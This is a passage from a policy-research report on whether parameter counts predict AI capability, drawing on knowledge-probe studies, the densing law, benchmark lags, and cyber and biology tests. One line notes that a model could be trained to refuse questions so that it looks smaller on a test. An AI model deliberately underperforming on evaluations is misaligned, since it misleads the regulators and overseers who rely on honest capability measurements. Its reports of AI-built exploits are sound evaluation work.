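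Even so, a small model can store a lot compared with what people have written down. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a seven-billion-parameter model could hold.

They also tested two of the things that make parameters hard to count. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters on each token, but its capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3. Rounding parameters to eight bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to four cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model rounded to four bits to fit on a laptop may therefore have lost many of its facts.

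### A test built from obscure facts

If storing facts takes parameters, a model's knowledge of obscure facts should indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tests this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest cover facts such as the capital of Portugal, and many of the hardest cover the research area of a little-known computer scientist. Li set the tiers using six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. None of the six models could answer the seventh-tier questions.

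Li posted the paper in April 2026 and later revised it. In the current version, the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters fit

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant

A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher, and one with twice as many scores about five points higher. Size explains 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count explains 67% of the variation and the active count explains 41%, which fits the finding that inactive experts still store facts.

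Li then added each model's release date to the formula, using 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the trend is indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been 1.29 points a month if these facts followed the "densing law", other researchers' claim that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months. Taken at face value, Li's estimate implies a halving time of almost three years for factual knowledge, and even the top of the interval implies about 14 months.

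Other benchmarks behaved differently. Li collected developers' published scores for open-weight models and fitted the same kind of trend:

| Benchmark | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size | Share of variation explained by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 | 52% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 | 69% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 | 70% |
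| SimpleQA (short questions on obscure facts) | 10 | 0.03 | 90% |

Ten models is a small sample, and developers tune their models for the better-known tests, which probably adds to the gains on the first three. But the trend on SimpleQA, which Li didn't design, was also close to zero.

### What survived the replication

The April version became known for a different claim, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two faults that had inflated this figure.

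The original scoring gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. According to the paper, a tier's average could go below zero, but the code raised negative averages to zero. This floor mostly helped small models, which guess more and refuse less. Removing it lowered scores from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion. The floor therefore flattened the line relating score to size, so the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. An extra 0.1 in score implied 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor and 2.3 times as many without it.

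The other fault was in the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, who often shared a name with someone else. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

Correcting both faults changed the estimates as follows:

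| Model | Actual parameters | April estimate | Corrected estimate | 90% range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not public | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not public | 40.8 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 0.8 to 26.5 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not public | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.2 to 6.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion | 0.12 to 3.9 trillion |
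| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 trillion | 0.59 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 0.10 to 3.2 trillion |

Benjamin and Lawrence don't put much trust in their own estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters. They take the size of the change from removing the floor as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models. Removing the floor also made the line fit the open models less well, and a commenter objected that there was no reason to call the score without the floor the correct one.

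In a reply printed under *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, the LessWrong version of the critique, Li largely agreed. Li had produced the paper in about four days with AI agents. Different scoring choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. The current version of the paper removes the penalty for wrong answers and excludes 89 faulty questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

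A regulator could use such a test to catch a tenfold error in a developer's stated model size, but not to decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. A developer could also make a model look smaller by training it to refuse questions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions and scored 51.1% overall, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15% and scored 72.6%.

The findings about open models held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that scores rise with the logarithm of parameter count and that total parameters predict knowledge better than active ones, though the gap is smaller than Li's figures suggest. The typical error in predicting a model's size was 1.49-fold for total parameters and 1.69-fold for active ones.

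They tested the lack of improvement over time most thoroughly. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the reasoning versions, left out the models that had defined the tiers, and scored with and without the floor. In every check, the trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, well short of the 1.17 points a month that the densing law predicted for the April data. They read the result more narrowly than Li did, as showing that models of a given size haven't become better at recalling obscure facts. The result doesn't contradict the gains on other tasks.

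### Why skills compress and facts don't

A skill is a procedure that covers many cases. A model that learns to check each step of a proof can do so on every proof, so better training can replace many memorised examples with a shorter procedure. This explains how a model with 1.5 billion parameters could outscore DeepSeek-V3 on competition mathematics. Unrelated facts can't be shortened this way, because knowing when one university opened barely helps a model work out when another did.

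A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated this failure from cases where the fact was never stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. They then asked ordinary questions about the same fact.

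In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The strongest closed models stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 26% to 34% without reasoning. Reasoning cut that share to 11% or 12%. The small models were therefore limited mainly by size and the large ones by recall. Reasoning mostly recovered facts the model had already stored, so it is less help to a small model that never stored them.

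The best evidence against a fixed link between size and knowledge comes from *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges et al., 2025). The researchers had a model write study material about every Wikipedia article, such as paraphrases, quizzes and timelines, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on a trillion tokens of this material mixed with ordinary text. The 8B model's SimpleQA score rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters.

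The small model didn't become as knowledgeable as the large ones in general. It scored 68.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, against 82.7% for the 405-billion-parameter model. But it did much better on the obscure facts its developers had chosen to teach. Li's flat trend describes models trained for general use, and most of them probably store far less than they could. A developer who cares about one subject can use that spare capacity to teach a model more about it.

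### Search as a substitute for memory

A model can also read a fact instead of remembering it. Lin and colleagues measured this on the SimpleQA questions that Wikipedia can answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.4% from memory and 65.9% when the prompt included the right articles. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 90.6% with the same articles, though it had also been trained to follow instructions, so size isn't the only difference. Documents make up for most of the missing facts, but larger models still seem to use them better.

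The model was given the right documents in that test, but small models can also find them. *Lucy* (2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 78.3% on SimpleQA with web search. That is more than three times what DeepSeek-V3 scored from memory, with about a four-hundredth of the parameters. *InfoAgent* (2025) reports 90.4% for a model with fewer than 15 billion parameters. SimpleQA suits search well, since its questions are short and each has a published source.

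Harder searches need a model that can tell where to look next. *Delegate or Pay* (2026) tested this on questions about a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, with one model directing the search and another reading the results. A model with four billion parameters could read the results, but directing the search took about 27 billion. When the directing model had nine billion parameters, accuracy fell by 4.1 points, and with two billion it fell by 18.7, because the smaller models lost track of the search and often gave no answer.

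The minimum model size needed to direct a search may also be falling. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model scored 69.9 on GAIA, a test of multi-step research tasks, a score comparable to those of many larger research agents. Directing a search is a skill, so smaller models should become able to do it, as they have with other skills.

### Dangerous capabilities that need stored facts

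Cyberattack probably depends least on stored facts. The model mostly reads code, guesses at a flaw and tests the guess, and it can often see the target's code. Manuals and lists of known flaws are public. AI research is similar, because the papers and code are mostly online and experiments show whether an idea works. The evidence on factual knowledge therefore gives little support for a parameter threshold in either area.

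Factual knowledge probably matters more for help with biological weapons. The relevant knowledge is specialised and spread over a large literature, and a novice may not know what to search for. A model with that knowledge can point out what the user has failed to ask. Search also leaves records, and search services can block it, although a user can avoid both problems by storing documents on the same computer as the model.

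Even for factual knowledge, a parameter threshold limits a model's breadth more than its depth in any one subject. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with four billion parameters can store eight billion bits, more than half of Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks combined. The literature of a single field is much smaller. The biological design tools that NTIA described, some with only hundreds of millions of parameters, are an extreme case of this specialisation.

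## How fast small models have caught up on benchmarks

The smallest model that can reach a given benchmark score has shrunk quickly, except on tests of factual recall. By most estimates, this size halves every two to six months, a period called the parameter halving time. Researchers also measure how many months small models trail the strongest ones. Both measures rest mainly on public tests, which developers can tune their models to pass.

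### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared released models with a family of reference models that all followed one training recipe. A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is then

density = effective size / actual size

A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size. The calculation has four steps:

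1. Train six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fit loss = a/N^α + b/D^β. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but the loss covers only the answers to benchmark questions.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. The reference models are too small for this, since most of them do no better than guessing, so Xiao and colleagues used larger models from the MiniCPM-3 series.
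3. For any other model, work backwards from its score to a loss, and from that loss to the size of reference model that would reach it after training on a trillion tokens.
4. Divide by the model's actual size.

Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, had a density of about 3, meaning it scored as the formula predicts for a reference model with about 27 billion parameters. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, so a reference model could match them with less than a tenth of the parameters. Going from 0.1 to 3 in 16 months is a 30-fold rise, or almost five doublings.

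Xiao and colleagues fitted a line to the highest density at each date:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Density grew exponentially at a rate of about 0.0073 per day across 29 open base models (models without later chat training), so it doubled about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (November 2025) covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density rises about 11-fold a year.

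MiniCPM-1 2.4B, from February 2024, roughly matched Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, with 35% of the parameters. This is close to the fitted line's prediction of about 40%.

### Objections to the law

The largest reference model has 828 million parameters and trained on about 50 billion tokens, so the 27-billion-parameter figure for Gemma depends on extrapolating 33-fold in size and 20-fold in data. Xiao and colleagues checked their curve against two models with tens of billions of parameters, and it predicted the models' scores well. But that check tested the step from loss to score, not the step from parameters to loss, where the extrapolation in size happens.

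The formula also becomes unstable for strong models. Solving it for N gives

effective size = [(loss − b/D^β) / a]^(−1/α)

As a model's loss falls toward b/D^β, the lowest loss any reference model can reach on a trillion tokens, the bracket approaches zero and the effective size grows without limit. A small gain in score can then look like a huge gain in density.

In a footnote to *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence say they distrust the result, partly because the reference models are small and partly because it doesn't control for obvious confounding factors. They also ask whether density rises simply because developers spend more compute on small models, which probably does explain much of the rise. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the reference models in the comparison were all trained on one trillion. Extra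 text brings diminishing returns, so that part of the trend can't last indefinitely.

The choice of benchmarks also favours fast growth. Four of the five test reasoning, mathematics or programming, and only MMLU depends heavily on knowledge. Li found no such growth for obscure facts. On MMLU, density doubled about every 4.7 months before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and about every three months afterwards.

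A four-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model, which is still far from the frontier. The record densities belonged to small models such as Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B, while Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models at the time, had a lower density. Tsinghua and Xiao and colleagues therefore both go too far when they conclude that the number of parameters needed to match the state of the art halves about every three months.

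Several of the researchers work at ModelBest, the company behind the MiniCPM models, which do well on this measure. One of their findings suggests that shrinking a model is difficult. Of the pruned and distilled models they examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its larger original, Gemma 2 27B. The small Llama models derived from Llama 3.1 8B were all less dense than the original. The comparison covers base models from before DeepSeek's R1, so it leaves out reasoning distillation.

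### Models that run on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag for the largest models that fit on one top gaming graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, has about 29.8 gibibytes (GiB) of usable memory. Epoch set aside 6.6 GiB for the text the model is working on and 2 GiB for other software. The remaining 21.2 GiB hold about 40 billion parameters at four-bit precision. The limit for the older RTX 4090 was 28 billion.

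Epoch then drew one trend line through the best scores of models under the limit and another through the best scores of any model, and averaged the distance between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

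The first three overlap, because the index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The memory allowance is also optimistic for reasoning models. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 15 gibibytes for its text, which by the same arithmetic lowers the limit on the newer card to about 25 billion parameters.

Epoch's data include each small model's parameter count, so they also show which sizes matched which earlier models on GPQA Diamond:

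| Small model | Parameters | Score | Earlier frontier model | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Medium (April 2024) | 14 billion | 33% | GPT-4, 31% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | 33 billion | 47% | Claude 3 Opus, 47% | 7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) | 33 billion | 62% | o1-mini, 62% | 4 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 32 billion | 74% | o1, 75% | 7 |
| Hunyuan 4B (August 2025) | 4.2 billion | 61% | o1-mini at a lower effort setting, 60% | 11 |

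Phi 3 Medium matched GPT-4 on GPQA with less than a hundredth of the parameters, if Epoch's unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is right. That match shows little, because GPQA questions have four options and random guessing would score 25%. The later rows are better evidence.

### The smallest model at a fixed score

The same data give rough halving times. If the smallest model to reach a score shrinks from N₁ to N₂ parameters, then

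halving time = time elapsed / log₂(N₁/N₂)

Qwen2.5 32B reached 47% on GPQA Diamond with 33 billion parameters, and Hunyuan 4B passed that score ten and a half months later with 4.2 billion. The ratio is 7.9, or about three halvings, so the halving time is about 3.5 months. Other scores give different answers:

| Fixed score | First listed model to reach it | Smallest listed model by August 2025 | Halving time |
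|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 47% | Qwen2.5 32B | Hunyuan 4B | 3.5 months |
| GPQA Diamond, 60% | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Hunyuan 4B | 2.1 months |
| MMLU-Pro, 70% | Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 4.1 months |
| MMLU-Pro, 50% | Phi 3 Medium | Hunyuan 4B | 8.9 months |

These figures are calculated from a handful of models. Epoch chose its list to find the strongest models that fit on a graphics card and included few very small ones, so a smaller model may have reached some of these scores earlier. That may partly explain why the last row is slow. Distilled reasoning models probably explain the fastest row, since reasoning helps a lot on GPQA and the first model to reach 60% was distilled from R1.

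Figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index imply a similar rate. The smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024, as Scientific American reported. That is a 142-fold reduction in two years, or a halving about every 3.4 months.

The starting point is wrong, though, because Chinchilla passed 60% in the same year with 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold and the halving time is almost six months. The other figure is faster partly because the 540-billion-parameter model was larger than it needed to be for its score.

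According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks. The Index credits cleaner training data. The ratio implies that Grok 4 has nearly 2.9 trillion parameters, so the comparison is only as reliable as that figure. Comparable results on "several benchmarks" are also a weaker standard than a fixed score on one test.

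### Small models in 2026

By spring 2026, models under 40 billion parameters were scoring close to much larger ones released in the same month. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists scores on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index:

| Model | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 10 |
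| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 117 billion | 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 31 billion | 39 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B (2026) | 35 billion | 43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (2026) | 27 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 47 |

Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B two days before DeepSeek released V4 Flash. A threshold of 30 billion total parameters would cover the DeepSeek model and exempt the Qwen model, though their scores differ by only one point. The scores come from full-precision versions running on servers, and the article estimates that a four-bit copy on a laptop would score one to three points lower.

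The article also calculates that intelligence on a laptop doubled every 10.7 months, because the top score rose from 10 to 47 in two years. But index scores aren't proportional to ability in the way that kilograms are proportional to weight, so a score of 46 doesn't mean 4.6 times the ability of a model that scores 10. The doubling time also can't be converted into a parameter halving time.

Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in Epoch AI's data from May 2026. It is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion total and three billion active parameters. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025 with 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind the frontier. That lag is closer to the 2025 lag on LMArena than to the six or seven months on the other measures.

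The same model scored within a point of Alibaba's own open-weight Qwen3-235B reasoning model from seven months earlier, with less than a sixth of the total parameters. This implies the parameter count needed for a given score halved about every 2.6 months. However, Epoch's range for the small model runs from 141 to 151, so its true score could be several points higher or lower.

### The lag for open-weight models of any size

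Most small models are open-weight, so the gap between the best open and closed models shows how much of small models' lag is unrelated to size. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on the Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. For each day, Epoch found the latest frontier model that the best open-weight model had plausibly matched. It randomly resampled the benchmark data many times and counted a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, which also suggests a gap of about seven months.

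Another method sets score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

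Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months, well above Epoch's figure. The gap has also reopened in LMArena votes, where Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, 7 in August 2024 and 49 in March 2026. These points work like chess ratings, so a lead of 49 means users prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time.

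The true gap may also be larger because closed developers hold back some of their strongest models. A regulator comparing public releases would then underestimate how long a capability had existed before a small open model reached it.

### How much public tests flatter small models

Contamination happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Public benchmarks and discussions of their answers are on the web. Even a small model has plenty of room to store leaked answers. The answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so 10,000 answers take 20,000 bits, plus whatever the model needs to recognise the questions. A four-billion-parameter model can store billions of bits.

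Developers can also raise scores without training on leaked questions. They can train on exercises that resemble the test, as Millidge argued Qwen3's developers did, or try several training mixtures and keep the one that produces the best score.

Reporting only the best of several versions also inflates scores. On a 200-question test, the measured score of a model with a true score of 60% will typically vary by about 3.5 points through chance. If a developer tests five equally good versions and reports the best, the reported score will be about four points too high on average. At the pace small models were improving on GPQA Diamond in 2024 and 2025, that equals about a month and a half of progress. Meta faced criticism in 2025 for using special variants of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard ranking and for possibly training on test data, which it disputed.

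Errors in the tests add further noise. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2% on a mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the rate across all of GSM8K is probably much lower. The chart behind those figures labels them "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty.

The difference between public and private tests gives a rough estimate of the total effect. Open-weight models appear to trail the frontier by about five months on public questions and about nine on private ones. If public tests understate small models' lag by the same four months, their lag of about seven months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro is really about 11. If public tests understate it in the same proportion instead, it is really about 13. Both figures are close to the 12.4 months that Epoch found on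 LMArena, where users write their own questions, although votes there also reward style.

The four-month difference may overstate the effect of contamination. All three reasoning benchmarks in the 17-benchmark comparison are private, so part of the difference may come from the type of task. Some outside companies that host open models may also run them badly, which would lower the models' scores on private tests. But Epoch warns that small open models are more likely than others to have been optimised for particular benchmarks, so the difference could be larger for them than for open-weight models in general.

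If the parameter count needed for a given benchmark score halves every 3.5 months, a four-month advantage is equivalent to having about 2.2 times as many parameters (2^(4/3.5)), and a six-month advantage to about 3.3 times as many. A model with 30 billion parameters may therefore perform on public tests like an equally well-trained model with 65 to 100 billion.

If this advantage stays constant, small models reach a given ability later than public scores suggest, but the halving time is unchanged. A threshold that seems to stop working in January on public scores would actually stop working around May. If developers are tuning to tests more heavily each year, the measured halving times are also too short.

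## Small models and dangerous capabilities

The benchmarks on which small models have caught up mostly test mathematics, science and programming, so they don't show directly whether a small model can break into a computer or help someone make a pathogen. Direct tests of those abilities exist, but few cover small models. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey in which only about a quarter of papers on AI hacking had evaluated local or small models. Government institutes mostly test the strongest open-weight models, which are large.

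Cyberattack has the best evidence, because researchers can run an attack safely on their own machines and see whether it worked.

### Large open-weight models and cyberattack

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (October 2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in August. They asked it to attack new versions of the Firefox browser, using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

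Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. But the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a flaw that Mozilla has since fixed.

GLM-5.3 is a large model. Even its reduced version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The first GLM-5, from February 2026, had 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters. A threshold of 30 billion total parameters would therefore cover GLM-5.3, so the Firefox result isn't evidence that such a threshold has stopped working.

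GLM-5.3 shows how little the parameter count reveals about a model's danger. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributes every gain to further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome into a working attack, called an exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in a government test. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3 is 54.4%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

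Outside testing by Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), although the two sets of scenarios may differ.

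Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of the result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai had not intended the jump in the model's ability to build exploits, which came from the rewards available in training.

Kimi K3, released in July with 2.8 trillion total parameters, scored 32% on ExploitBench in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It never managed to run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3, which is nearly four times as large if GLM-5.3 is about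 the size of the first GLM-5. However, Z.ai and the institutes may have run the test differently.

The date of release tracks these models' abilities better than their size does. Three recent estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks are close together:

| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
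| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The first row comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The second follows from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had similar cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Epoch AI used a version of its capabilities index built only from cyber benchmarks.

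### Cyber tests of models under 40 billion parameters

Meta tested its own 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM) against three larger open models on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Challenges solved |
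|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 32 billion | 32 billion | 10 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 7 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Coder (main version) | 480 billion | 35 billion | 10 of 40 |

CWM matched a model with 15 times as many total parameters. With only 40 challenges, chance can easily change a model's score by three, so the four scores are hard to tell apart. All four models came out between April and September 2025, and size made no visible difference among them.

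*Beyond Fable*, by the German security company SRLabs, describes a newer test of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total parameters and about three billion active ones. The model looked for security flaws while running entirely on a Mac laptop. Its findings came close to those of the leading cloud models, but only when suitable software guided it. SRLabs got the best results by combining the local model with a cloud model that never saw the source code.

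### Can small models find what Mythos found?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and built working attacks on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* pooled about fifteen benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, mainly in building exploits. If small models could do the same work, restricting Mythos would achieve little, and parameter count would already have stopped working as a proxy for cyberattack capability.

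Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of the ability was already widely available. He works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. He took code containing flaws that Anthropic had described, isolated the relevant part, and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including gpt-oss-20b, which has only 3.6 billion active parameters.

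Finding a flaw in flawed code is only half the test. After a reader raised the point, Fort also gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. He had asked them about a subtler flaw as well, a 27-year-old error in the OpenBSD operating system, and graded their answers:

| Model | Total parameters | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Times it called the fixed FreeBSD code safe |
|---|---|---|---|
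| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | C | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | B+ | not listed |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | F | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | A− | 0 of 3 |

A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have done as well as gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD code, so the eight successes on the flawed code are weak evidence that the models understood the flaw.

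False alarms matter because real software is large. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are flawed. A model that flags all ten, but also flags half of the sound functions, produces about 5,000 warnings, of which about one in 500 is real. An attacker can test warnings automatically by trying to build an exploit, but Fort didn't test whether small models could do that and asked them only to describe how an attack might work.

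Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by showing them where to look. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus) the whole file containing each flaw. In eight attempts each, none described either flaw completely and correctly. The models did better when they saw only the flawed function. On the FreeBSD flaw, Qwen3.6-Plus then matched the two best closed models in six of its eight attempts. Semgrep says Fort's prompts also described how the flaw worked.

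Semgrep's test shows that finding a flaw in a large body of code is a different and harder task than recognising one in a short extract. It doesn't show that model size was the obstacle, because it included no small models and the three leading closed models also failed on whole files. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort described the extracts as "toy experiments with tiny models" and pointed to AISLE's full system as better evidence of what cheap models can do with good software around them. That system has found many real flaws, but it uses a range of models, so its record doesn't show how much the small ones contribute.

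In Fort's grades, larger models did somewhat better on the hard flaw. The three with more than 100 billion total parameters got A+, A− and B−, and the three with fewer than 40 billion got B+, C and F. The active count was no guide, since the best answer came from a model with about five billion active parameters. Gemma 4 31B, from 2026, got a better grade than DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, despite having less than a twentieth of its total parameters. One flaw is too little to establish a rate, but together with CWM's results and GLM-5.3's jump at constant size, the grades suggest that parameter count is a weak guide to cyber ability among models of the same year and a worse one between years.

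### Biological knowledge by model size

The usual tests of biological knowledge ask questions close to what a weapon-maker would need to know without asking for the dangerous details themselves. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, has more than 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology. Guessing would score 25%. Their results for four models released in 2023 were:

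| Model | Total parameters | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7 billion | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| Yi-34B | 34 billion | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 74.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4 | not public | 82.2% | 83.4% |

The gap between Zephyr and Yi is about five points for each doubling of size. That is close to the slope Bojie Li found for obscure facts, which suggests that this test mostly measures stored knowledge. But Zephyr, with seven billion parameters, answered most of the questions correctly.

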